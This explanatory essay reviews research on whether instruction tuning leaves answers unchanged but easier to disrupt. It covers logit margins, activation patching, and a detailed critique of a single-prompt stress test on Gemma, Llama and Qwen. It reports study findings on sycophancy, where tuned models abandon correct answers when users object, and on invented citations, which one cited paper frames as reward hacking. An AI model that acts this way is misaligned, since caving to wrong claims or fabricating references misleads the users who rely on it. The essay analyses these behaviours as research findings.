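# Whether instruction tuning improves surface performance while degrading robustness

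## What instruction tuning changes, and what robustness can mean

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer takes a model that only continues text and trains it on requests paired with good responses until it answers requests. The tuned model's answers keep to the question, come in a usable form and stop when they are complete. These gains are easy to see, but it is much harder to tell whether the answers have also become easier to disrupt. A tuned model may name the same capital cities as the original model but abandon a correct answer when a user objects, or leave out half the content of an explanation when a user forbids commas. Robustness is the degree to which answers, or their quality, stay the same under a specified disturbance. Researchers have measured it by running tuned and untuned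 versions of the same model on the same questions, with mixed results.

### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes its state as "knowledge without behavior". Given "The capital of France is", a base model will very likely produce "Paris". Given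 "What is the capital of France?", it may produce the answer, or it may produce more quiz questions, because quizzes are common on the web.

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. For a request $x$ and a demonstrated response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

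which is small when the model gives each token of the demonstration a high probability. No term in this sum depends on what the model would do if a user reworded the request or contradicted the answer. Robustness may improve or decline as a side effect, but the objective does not aim at it.

Preference training usually comes next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a pipeline. The tuned model writes several responses to one request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models working from a prompt.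 Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model. Its training objective directly uses the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). In some pipelines, another language model, rather than a person, judges the responses using written principles.

Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that a program checks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two such runs, which start from different SFT checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) and produce two products, one of them for longer reasoning. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training when training models for reasoning and agent work. The stages also don't have to follow a single sequence.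 For its V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek first trains separate experts for different domains, each with SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merges them by distillation, in which a single model learns to reproduce the experts' behavior.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model before releasing the result as the instruct model. Fine-tuning is the broadest term and means any further training of an existing model, including training a customer later does on an instruct model.

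### What a comparison with the base model can show

In a paired comparison, researchers test a base model and the instruct model made from it on the same items. Both have the same architecture and pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how the researchers ran the test. The prompt format can also affect the results, because instruct models are trained on a chat format with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and base models are not. To check for this, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran every model in both formats in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found that the chat format neither created nor removed sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. One base model, OLMo-2, stopped answering with a letter in the second turn of a conversation, so they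 excluded it from that part of the study.

The main limit of comparing an instruct model with its base is that the instruct model has usually been through two or three kinds of training, so a difference between them may not come from instruction tuning. The literature's terminology obscures this. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) use "instruction-tuned" to mean the endpoint of the vendor's whole pipeline, and say so. They had little choice, because only OLMo2, of the six model families they tested, offers base, SFT, DPO and final versions at matched sizes. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) attribute the fragility they found to instruction tuning specifically. But they compared base models with released instruct models, which can suggest that post-training is responsible but can't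 show which stage.

Published intermediate checkpoints show that the same training stage can have different effects in different recipes. Yao and colleagues followed 13 checkpoints from five lineages. After a correct answer, they sent the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and counted how often the model gave the answer up. In Tülu-3, an open recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base, this happened most after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo-2, where they had no figure for the base, it rose from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint and again to the final model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a third pattern in OLMo-3-7B, where the rate of sycophantic agreement, a related behavior, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning.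 Comparing only the Tülu-3 base and the final release would have shown an increase in sycophancy, but not that the rise came with SFT and that DPO partly reversed it. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also responds differently to supervised tuning and to preference training.

A study that pairs a tuned model with its base can still pick the wrong base. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares base, SFT and later checkpoints in seven lineages. For InternLM2-7B, the developers had published two possible bases, one of which had received additional pretraining and was not the version the SFT model came from. According to its release, the SmolLM2 SFT model came from a parent with a longer context window than the published base that the study used. These differences may be harmless, but any effects they have would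 appear in a paired comparison as effects of tuning.

All of this requires a public base version, which the best-known models lack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their Claude, GPT and Gemini models as services and publish no base weights, so outsiders cannot run both the base and tuned versions. Availability varies among strong open models. DeepSeek listed base versions of both V4 models for download alongside the preview, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. In August 2026 a newer release, described in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), superseded the preview. Anyone who wants to pair the newer release with the published base would first have to establish that it descends from that base. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* is a public base model of an older generation. The announcement page for the next generation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, listed a single planned download, the K3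 model itself. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights of K3's successor followed in November 2026. It is unclear whether a base version exists for either model.

Cost also limits which models get studied. Most of the paired evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with some checks on models of up to about 72 billion, and many of those models date from 2024. How far the results apply to the systems most people now use has to be inferred.

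### Three ways for answers to stay the same

"The answers did not change" can mean at least three things. The loosest is that average accuracy is the same. Suppose a base model and its instruct model each get 80 of 100 questions right. They may get the same 80 right, or they may have only 60 correct answers in common, in which case tuning has corrected 20 answers and made 20 others wrong without changing the average.

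A stricter reading requires both models to get the same items right. De Marez and colleagues apply this by keeping only the items on which both models favor the truth before any pressure begins. This makes the comparison fair but excludes items where tuning fixed or introduced an error.

The third reading concerns the probability a model assigns to its answer. Two models can rank the same option first on every item while one of them gives it only slightly more probability than its second choice. Yao and colleagues found that this is the normal case. On three of their four multiple-choice question sets, post-training changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, it changed accuracy by up to 17 points. Post-training also increased the typical gap in log-probability between the model's answer and its second choice by a factor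 of between two and twenty.

### Margins, pushes and flips

That lead is the margin. If $a$ is the model's preferred answer and $b$ its nearest rival, with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$, then

$$m = \log p(a) - \log p(b) = z_a - z_b.$$

The second equality holds because softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels. Some studies use the same arithmetic to measure the lead over the wrong answer a user is about to suggest, instead of the lead over the nearest rival.

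Suppose two models both answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, with "Lyon" as the runner-up. The first has a margin of 2.0, which makes Paris about 7.4 times as probable as Lyon, or 88% to 12% if those were the only two options. The second has a margin of 0.3, or 57% to 43% on the same basis. Both models score the same on this question in an accuracy test. Now suppose the user adds "I think it's Lyon", and this shifts each margin by 0.5 toward Lyon. The first model's margin falls to 1.5, so it still answers "Paris", but the second's falls to −0.2, so it answers "Lyon". This change of answer is called a flip, and it happens when the shift exceeds the margin.

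The equal push was an assumption, and real models need not satisfy it. De Marez and colleagues therefore split the difference between two models under pressure into two parts. Write $S_0$ for the margin of the truth over a given false answer before the pressure, and $\Delta S$ for the change that the pressure causes. Then the difference between models 1 and 2 afterwards is

$$\left(S_0^{(2)} - S_0^{(1)}\right) + \left(\Delta S^{(2)} - \Delta S^{(1)}\right).$$

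The first bracket compares how strongly the models favored the truth before the remark, and the second compares how far the same remark moved them. If the remark had shifted the confident model by 2.5 instead of 0.5, that model would have flipped too. A flip rate depends on both parts, so a model with a low flip rate may give a user's false claim little weight, or it may give the claim a lot of weight but have strongly favored the truth beforehand.

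Raw logits are also hard to compare across models because their scale can differ. If every logit in a model were multiplied by four, with and without the remark, the margins and the shifts caused by the remark would become four times as large, but no answer would change. A tuned model with larger margins can therefore look more sensitive to pressure than it is. De Marez and colleagues correct for this by dividing each shift by the spread of that model's starting margins.

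### What researchers disturb

A perturbation is a change that researchers make to see whether it changes the model's answer. The mildest kind rewords the request but keeps its meaning. The second kind adds a statement, such as a false claim, an expert's supposed opinion, or a user's insistence. The third kind leaves the text alone and alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The fourth kind restricts the output. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues add a sentence such as "Do not use any commas in your response", but the software does not block the forbidden tokens. The responses in that study are whole explanations, which no single margin describes, so the researchers compare their quality instead.

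A model can withstand one of these and fail under another, so a claim about robustness has to specify the perturbation. It also has to show whether the tuned model changes more than its base under the same perturbation, regardless of where each started. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that adding a request for citations to a question sharply raised the rate of invented references in post-trained models but not in their original base models. The gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following could produce this result, since the post-trained models did supply the citations the prompt requested. The same doubt applies to every perturbation that is itself an instruction, because a base model that is unaffected may be robust or may have failed to act on the instruction.

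### Looking inside with activation patching

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state, and passes these states through a stack of layers, often 32 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Each layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network). The attention heads move information between positions, for example from the word "France" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce an answer. The MLP block then transforms the state at each position separately, and there is evidence that these blocks play a large part in recalling facts. The model computes the logits from the last layer's state.

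Researchers can switch off a head or a block and watch the output. Activation patching, or causal tracing, is more selective. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, use pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and have the model label each one TRUE or FALSE. The procedure takes three runs:

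1. The model processes the true statement, and the researchers save the hidden state at every layer and every token.
2. It processes the false statement, and they save those states as well.
3. It processes the false statement again, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the state with its counterpart from the first run.

They then measure $\log \left(P(\text{TRUE}) / P(\text{FALSE})\right)$, which is again a margin. If overwriting one state turns the answer from FALSE to TRUE, that state carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for each layer and token shows which states carry such information. This takes 320 runs for a ten-token statement in a 32-layer model.

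Overwriting the state of "Seattle" with that of "Paris" before the first layer is equivalent to swapping the words, so success there is expected. The map is useful because it shows how the effect moves to other positions in later layers. Du and colleagues draw the map separately for base, SFT-only and fully post-trained models. They also copy states from one model into another to test whether the tuned model can still use what its base computed. Neither procedure measures how easily a user could talk the model out of its answer, and two models with the same map may have very different margins.

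### A strong hypothesis and a weak one

The strong form of the hypothesis that tuning harms robustness is that instruction tuning generally improves a model's answers but makes them easier to break. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues come close to this claim when they call the fragility they measured "a specific artifact of instruction tuning". But results from one kind of perturbation cannot support a general claim. That would require losses under several perturbations and in several model families, as well as evidence from intermediate checkpoints that instruction tuning, rather than a later training stage, caused the losses. Yao and colleagues' finding of larger margins already counts against the strong form, because a larger margin protects the answer against an equal push.

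The weak form is only that unchanged answers do not show unchanged robustness. The two models that answer "Paris" establish this by arithmetic, but experiments are needed to measure how often real models differ in this way and by how much. The weak form does not predict whether tuning will raise or lower robustness. A tuned model that kept its accuracy and became harder to mislead would support it as much as one that became easier to mislead, but would contradict the strong form. A developer who fine-tunes a model and finds its benchmark accuracy unchanged has therefore learned nothing yet about how the model will hold up when a user argues with it.

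## One factual prompt in three model families: the Neural MRI stress test

To look for fragility behind an unchanged answer, Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, damaged the base and instruct versions of three small models in the same places and counted how often each version stopped giving that answer. Tuning appeared to make Google's Gemma more fragile and Meta's Llama less fragile, and to leave Alibaba's Qwen about the same. Jeong explains all three outcomes with one rule and argues that a scan of the base model can predict them. But the stress test used a single unfinished sentence, "The capital of France is", which is too little evidence for such a broad rule.

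### Damaging one component at a time

Jeong, who trained as a physician, wants to study AI models the way medicine studies patients. The tool for this is Neural MRI, an open-source program that presents standard interpretability methods as kinds of brain scan. For example, its "fMRI" records activations, and its "DTI" is a form of causal tracing. According to the project page, Claude, Anthropic's model, implemented the program and ran the case experiments.

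The stress test uses the perturbation engine described in *Neural MRI Scanner*, the program's documentation. During a single pass through the model, the engine changes the output of one component, either the attention or the MLP block of one layer. It sets the output to zero (zero mode), doubles it (amplify mode) or replaces it with an average activation (ablate mode). The weights don't change, so every test starts from an intact model.

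An earlier comparison in the same paper explains why Jeong pairs each model with its own base. Gemma's activity was spread over all its layers, while nearly all of Llama's was in the MLP blocks of the first two. Each model looks abnormal when judged by the other, Llama as diseased and Gemma as wasteful. Jeong therefore gave up on a universal "normal" and compared each model with itself under stress.

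For the paired test, Jeong chose eight components in each model and perturbed each one in three modes, for a total of 24 perturbations per model. Any change in the most probable next token counted as a flip.

| Model | Version | Most probable next token | Flips | Logit change on removing the critical component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | base | "a", 20.7% | 0 of 30 | no such component found |
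| Gemma-2-2B | instruct | "Paris", 20.2% | 8 of 24 | no such component found |
| Llama-3.2-3B | base | "Paris", 24.4% | 4 of 24 | −17.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | instruct | "Paris", 69.8% | 2 of 24 | −17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | base | "Paris", 45.1% | 3 of 24 | −18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | instruct | "Paris", 51.1% | 3 of 24 | −18.1 |

The critical component is the first layer's MLP block in Llama and the first layer's attention block in Qwen. Removing the MLP block from Llama left the model unable to produce coherent text.

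Jeong does not relate the logit changes to a margin, and they don't behave like changes in one. In base Gemma, the largest change was −0.91, from zeroing the MLP block in layer 20, yet the probability of the top prediction rose from 20.7% to 24.7%. That can happen if the logits of rival tokens fall further. Jeong also describes instruct Gemma's answer as being on a knife edge, since a change of only +0.042 flipped it. If that is the change in the logit of "Paris", then a rival's logit rose by more, and we can't tell how close the two were beforehand. The probabilities imply a minimum margin only in instruct Llama, where "Paris" had 69.8%, so no rival could have had more than 30.2% and the margin was at least 0.84.

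### What Gemma's flips were

The case for harm depends entirely on Gemma, the only family in which flips increased. It is also the only family in which tuning changed the answer. Base Gemma continues the sentence with "a", as in "The capital of France is a city of two million people", which is a valid continuation because the prompt doesn't require a name. The increase from zero flips to eight therefore compares the stability of two different answers, "a" in the base model and "Paris" in the tuned one.

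Only the Llama and Qwen results can be used here to test whether an answer can stay the same but become easier to break. Llama's flips fell from four to two and Qwen's stayed at three, so neither family shows a loss of robustness.

In Gemma's eight flips, the damaged model's next token was a colon or a pair of asterisks, not another city. Jeong takes this as a sign that tuning introduced chat-formatting representations that compete with factual recall, and calls the result "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm done by a treatment. But two asterisks open bold type in Markdown, and chat models often write sentences like "The capital of France is **Paris**". A model that flips from "Paris" to the asterisks may therefore be about to give the same answer in bold. Because the test looked at only one token, it doesn't show whether the model lost the fact or only changed the formatting. Letting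 the damaged model write four or five more tokens would have settled this.

The prompt format makes this worse. Jeong used the same standardized prompt for every model and mentions no chat template for the stress test. The results also suggest that the models received the prompt as raw text, because an instruct model given the sentence in a user's turn would normally start a new reply, probably with "The", instead of continuing with "Paris". If so, the instruct models were prompted outside the format they were trained on, which could explain part of the closeness between "Paris" and the formatting marks.

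Jeong's later paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), gives a reason to care about such details. It measures how models represent emotions internally, and the chat template is one of eight implementation choices it varies. Varying those choices lowered the correlation between measurements of the same model to about 0.02 or 0.03. The template was only one of the eight, and the paper studied emotions rather than capitals, but the drop shows how much a result of this kind can depend on the protocol.

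### How much the counts can carry

Llama's improvement amounts to two fewer flips. Across both versions there were six flips in 48 runs, and Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would split those six at least as unevenly as four and two. Only a three–three split is more even, so

$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{24}{3}\binom{24}{3}}{\binom{48}{6}} \approx 0.67.$$

A gap this large or larger would turn up by chance two times in three. Pairing the runs doesn't strengthen the evidence. Jeong names two weak points that disappeared after tuning, the attention block in layer 5 and the MLP block in layer 24. If those were the only outcomes that changed, both changes went the same way, which would happen by chance half the time.

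The flip counts therefore give no reason to put Llama and Qwen in separate categories. Confidence rose much more in Llama, where the odds of "Paris" increased about sevenfold, than in Qwen, where they increased by roughly a quarter. Llama's two remaining flips quite possibly both came from its first-layer MLP block, where the damage is so great that no realistic gain in confidence would have prevented a flip.

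Gemma's numbers look much stronger. The base figure comes from an earlier run with ten components and 30 perturbations, so the comparison is 8 of 24 against 0 of 30, and Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.0007. If the eight components of the paired test were among those ten, the matched comparison is 8 of 24 against 0 of 24, with p ≈ 0.004. If the perturbations are independent, chance is a poor explanation for either result.

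Tests on the same block aren't independent, because zeroing it and replacing its output with an average remove much of the same information. One important block can therefore easily account for two or three flips. Jeong doesn't break down Gemma's eight flips by component. If they came from only three of the eight components, the fair comparison is three of eight against none of eight, and p rises to 0.2. If each component contributed one, p is about 0.0002. Some clustering seems likely, since Jeong describes a circuit concentrated around layer 22.

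The 24 perturbations are also dependent in a way that recounting the components would not fix, because they all test the same answer with the same margin. If "Paris" barely leads the asterisks before any perturbation, almost any disturbance will reverse their order, so all 24 results reflect that one small margin. Repeating the tests would add no information, since the same input and the same damage produce the same output. The variation that matters is between prompts and between models, but the study has only one prompt and one model pair for each pattern. Another prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is", might have produced different results.

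A different kind of task would almost certainly give different results. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed groups of components from a Qwen and a Falcon model, which both combine attention with another way of processing sequences. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 0% under nearly all the removals, while the loss on TruthfulQA was below 6% in most conditions.

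### The same operation at different strengths

Comparing flips also assumes that zeroing a component does the same amount of damage in both versions of a model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why this need not hold. They had models judge statements true or false, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact asserted. Let a component's activation be $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Overwriting the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

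$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model is unchanged. At 0 the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at −1 it has its value from the other prompt and supports the opposite verdict.

Suppose the two activations are 1 and −1. Setting the component to zero gives a dose of 0, which only removes the signal. If the activations are 6 and 2, the same operation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and goes well past the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues worked with single directions inside components, whereas Jeong zeroed whole blocks, but there is no reason to think that zeroing is better calibrated for blocks. Tuning could have shifted Gemma's activations so that zeroing was a stronger intervention than in the base model, which would raise the flip count even if the answer had lost none of its support.

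Surviving an ablation can also have more than one explanation. Jeong takes base Gemma's 30 passes as evidence that it processes information redundantly. But in the four instruct models Ahmad and colleagues tested, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Later parts of the network normally counteract those neurons. When the experimenters weakened the neurons' signal, this counteraction also weakened, which offset some of the damage. Base checkpoints responded the same way, so tuning had not created the mechanism.

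Language models also normally tolerate a lot of damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers or swapped neighboring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. By that rough comparison, base Gemma's perfect score is good but not remarkable, and the instruct version's 16 passes out of 24 are on the low side.

### Did Gemma lack the circuit?

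According to Jeong, the effect of tuning depends on whether the base model already has a circuit, or set of connected components, that retrieves the fact. If the model has none, as is supposedly the case in Gemma, tuning must build one, and the new circuit is concentrated and fragile. If the model has a weak circuit, as in Llama, tuning strengthens it. If the circuit is already strong, as in Qwen, tuning barely changes it.

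This hypothesis is sensible, and it has some support in Llama, where causal tracing identified the same components, the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 2, before and after tuning, with nearly identical scores. But a rule with three categories and one model in each would fit any result. It is also unclear what makes Qwen's circuit strong and Llama's weak, apart from base probabilities of 45.1% and 24.4%. The two base models were almost level on flips.

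The weakest step is the claim that base Gemma had no circuit for capitals. The evidence is that it wrote "a", which doesn't show whether the model could retrieve "Paris" in a context that called for it. Jeong reports no probability for "Paris" in the base model, so it might have been the second most likely token.

Jeong's own tracing experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that tuning created a new circuit in layer 22. Jeong ran base Gemma on the sentence with "France" replaced by "Poland", then restored individual components to see which ones carried the difference. Late MLP blocks had the highest recovery scores, led by layer 22 at 0.767, where a score near 1 would mean that one component restored almost the whole effect. Jeong concluded that these layers held country-specific knowledge.

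According to the paper, this kind of tracing tracks the probability of "the correct token". The explanation has a problem whichever token that was. If it was "Paris", base Gemma already had components linking France to Paris, so the circuit was not missing. If it was "a", the trace shows how Gemma predicts an article, and calling layer 22 a store of knowledge about countries was premature.

Other work makes a missing circuit even less likely. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how Gemma-2 2B handles tasks it has to pick up from examples in the prompt. For one such task, pairing countries with capitals, it lists attention heads in layers 12 to 17 that pass information from the earlier pairs to the point where the model must answer. Those pairs indicate that a capital should come next, which Jeong's bare sentence does not.

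How much a base model appears to know depends heavily on the prompt. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a 2026 competition on listing facts from a model's memory. A base model that completed text after a few worked examples scored 0.68, while its instruct version scored 0.57 in a chat interface. Khalil and Mourad attribute the gap to the weights rather than the prompting, although the two scores differ in both. Still, a suitably prompted base model can recall facts better than the tuned one, and Jeong could easily have checked whether this holds for Gemma by putting two example capitals before the test sentence.

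A simpler account fits the same numbers. Base Gemma may have encoded the capital but given "a" a higher probability as the next token. Tuning may then have trained it to end short factual statements with the fact, often in bold, which would explain why "Paris" came first with formatting marks close behind. This would require only a change in next-token probabilities, not a new circuit. This account is also a guess, but it predicts that the damaged model would usually still write "Paris" a token or two late, whereas Jeong's account predicts that it would often fail to write it.

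### Whether a scan of the base model predicts anything

The paper's boldest claim is that a scan of a base model "can predict where fine-tuning will fail". The three patterns do not yet show this, because Jeong stated the rule that sorts them after running the base and instruct versions of all three families. Testing the rule would require recording the expected pattern for new families from their base scans alone, before running the instruct models.

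The claim about critical components has stronger support. Before the paired test, causal tracing had given Llama's first-layer MLP block an importance of 0.997 and Qwen's first-layer attention block an importance of 1.000, and removing these components later caused severe damage. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods are so similar. Causal tracing corrupts a component, the stress test removes it, and both measure the effect on the output. The base models were already fragile at these points, and fine-tuning changed the damage by about 1%.

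That stability is probably the study's firmest result, though dependence on the first layer is not unique to these families. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were deleted one at a time, only the first was crucial. Two tuned models that kept this dependence don't establish what Jeong calls "architectural vulnerabilities that no amount of training can fix". Each was tuned with one developer's recipe, and neither recipe was meant to remove the dependence.

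The labels "MLP-dominant" and "attention-dominant" also need evidence from more than one prompt. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 100 facts per model in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They also found early attention important in Qwen, but blocking early attention clearly reduced recall in Llama-3.2-3B, the model Jeong labels MLP-dominant.

A control experiment could show whether the dominance patterns are related to factual recall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and, using the standard analysis, found apparent responses to social emotion. The paper recommends running interpretability methods on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a randomly initialized Llama also seemed to depend on its first MLP block, the pattern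 would be architectural, as Jeong says, but would reveal nothing about how Llama recalls capitals. If the pattern vanished, pretraining must have produced it, and further training might change it.

It is odd that Jeong treats Gemma's flips as a disorder, because he argues against this in the same paper. Mistral 7B, another small model, behaved wildly in a survival simulation and at first received a diagnosis. Jeong withdrew it, reasoning that an irregular heartbeat at full exertion on a treadmill is a trait, not a disease, unless it also appears outside the test. Users of Gemma don't zero MLP blocks, so by the same reasoning the eight flips are a trait unless something in ordinary use, such as a reworded question or a misleading remark, brings out the same weakness.

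### Follow-ups

No one appears to have independently rerun the stress test. Jeong's research has moved on to other subjects. *M-CARE* (2026) proposes a standard format for case reports on model behavior, and *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares ways of finding emotion representations and using them to steer a model.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, which compares six base models with their instruct versions, comes closest to a second test of the rule. In five families, tuning barely changed the arrangement of 21 emotions, with correlations of 0.92 or more between base and instruct. In the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, the arrangement changed a lot. Jeong infers that tuning reorganizes a base model's contents only if the model is "not yet organized", which closely resembles the earlier rule about circuits.

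The exception is again a single small Gemma model, Gemma-3 1B, on which the method works badly. The paper advises against trusting its cosine-based comparisons when anisotropy, the tendency of a model's internal states to point the same way, exceeds 0.95. Gemma-3 1B's anisotropy was 0.997 before tuning and 0.982 after. The study damaged no components and counted no flips, so even a clean result would not have changed the stress test's findings.

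Repeating the test on a hundred countries would be easy. All six models are public, and according to the tool's documentation, the Llama and Qwen models each need less than 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Gemma needs somewhat more than 12.

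## Where facts are stored before and after tuning

Jeong's claim that tuning built a new recall circuit in Gemma was based on one sentence. Du and colleagues compared base and tuned models on hundreds of statements and found little sign of new pathways. The hidden states that determine whether a model calls a statement true were in almost the same places before and after tuning. But this is weak evidence about robustness, because maps of these locations don't show how strongly the model favors its answer.

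### Mapping the influential states

Du and colleagues used base, instruct and SFT-only versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. Groups outside Meta and Mistral trained the SFT-only versions from the same base models, using data from the open Tülu recipes. Because the SFT-only and instruct versions had different supervised data, a difference between them can't be attributed to preference training alone.

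The statements are about cities and countries, the sizes of numbers, and Spanish words. Some sets contain negated statements ("is not in"). Each prompt gives two true and two false examples with their labels, then the test statement and the words "This statement is:". The researchers patched single states from each true statement into its false partner and recorded how far the model's verdict moved toward TRUE. To average the results, they needed statements whose tokens line up, so they kept only cities with three-token names and countries with one-token names. That left 238 city pairs for Llama, but only 11 to 33 pairs in each of the Spanish sets.

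In both families, patching had a strong effect at the subject, the object and the last token, and little effect elsewhere. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between Llama's base and instruct maps ranged from 0.9805 to 0.9978, and the range for its SFT version was nearly the same. Correlations were similarly high for Mistral's instruct version. For Mistral's SFT version, they were at least 0.9675 except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. On that set, the SFT model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% for false statements, and patching can't show what changes an answer to TRUE when it is already TRUE.

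To check whether tuning affects only facts that appear in the tuning data, Du and colleagues tested facts that GPT-4o had extracted from the Tülu data. The correlations were all above 0.996. However, because those statements vary in length, the researchers averaged the tokens into three groups, which makes it easier for two maps to agree.

### What the normalization removes

Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal bins. They set values in the lower ten bins to 0 and assigned the upper ten bins 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

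Suppose the log-ratio of TRUE to FALSE runs from −4, where patching has no effect, to 4, where it fully reverses the verdict. A state that raises the ratio to −0.4 moves it 45% of the way but scores 0, the same as a state that does nothing. Tuning could strengthen or weaken the effect of many such states without changing the map.

The zeros also make a high correlation easy to reach. Suppose a map has 320 states, of which 40 score 1 in the base model and the rest score 0. If tuning halved the scores of four of the 40, the correlation would still be 0.986, and if it halved 20 of them, the correlation would be 0.94. In several comparisons, at least one state did differ by 0.5. Du and colleagues give correlations only for the normalized maps. The raw maps might correlate less well, though part of any drop could be noise among states that hardly matter.

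Studies using other methods mostly support the view that facts stay in the same place after tuning. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one person or place across many prompts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama cut their measure of recall about him to 12% of its normal level and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The locations of such neurons were nearly the same in the instruct version. The evidence that these neurons affect recall was weaker in other model families.

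*Moir* (2026), a study of methods for editing facts in models, reports causal tracing on 100 prompts for each of three base–instruct pairs. The profile of effects across layers barely changed in OLMo2-7B, and Llama-3.1's sometimes had sharper peaks after tuning. In Qwen3-8B, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14, but effects were strong from layer 8 to layer 17, so the shift may be a small change in the shape of a plateau.

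*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that patching activations shows where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where the weights store it. The location that patching finds also depends on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing put the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. Du and colleagues held the wording fixed within each set, so their maps show that tuning leaves the influential states in place for a given template.

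The result is also limited by the task, which tests whether the model can recognize a fact rather than produce it, since a statement like "The city of Seattle is in France" already names the country. The four labeled examples show the base model how to answer, which is much of what tuning would otherwise teach it. This makes the comparison fair, but the maps can't show whether tuning changed unaided recall, on which Khalil and Mourad found that a base model did better than its instruct version.

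### Copying states from one model to the other

Two models can use the same locations but represent the fact differently there. To test for this, Du and colleagues copied one model's states on the true statement into another model's run on the false statement. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) had introduced patching between models in a study of entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text describes. The base model's circuit for entity tracking persisted in three fine-tuned versions, which had added components to it.

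Copying a state from the base model into a tuned one almost always moved the verdict toward TRUE, as the tuned model's own state would have. Copying a state from a tuned model into its base often failed to do so. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations and adds new ones. Here, a new representation is one that the base model's later layers can't use, and it need not contain any new fact. The evidence is a series of heat maps without success rates, so it's hard to say how often the copying failed.

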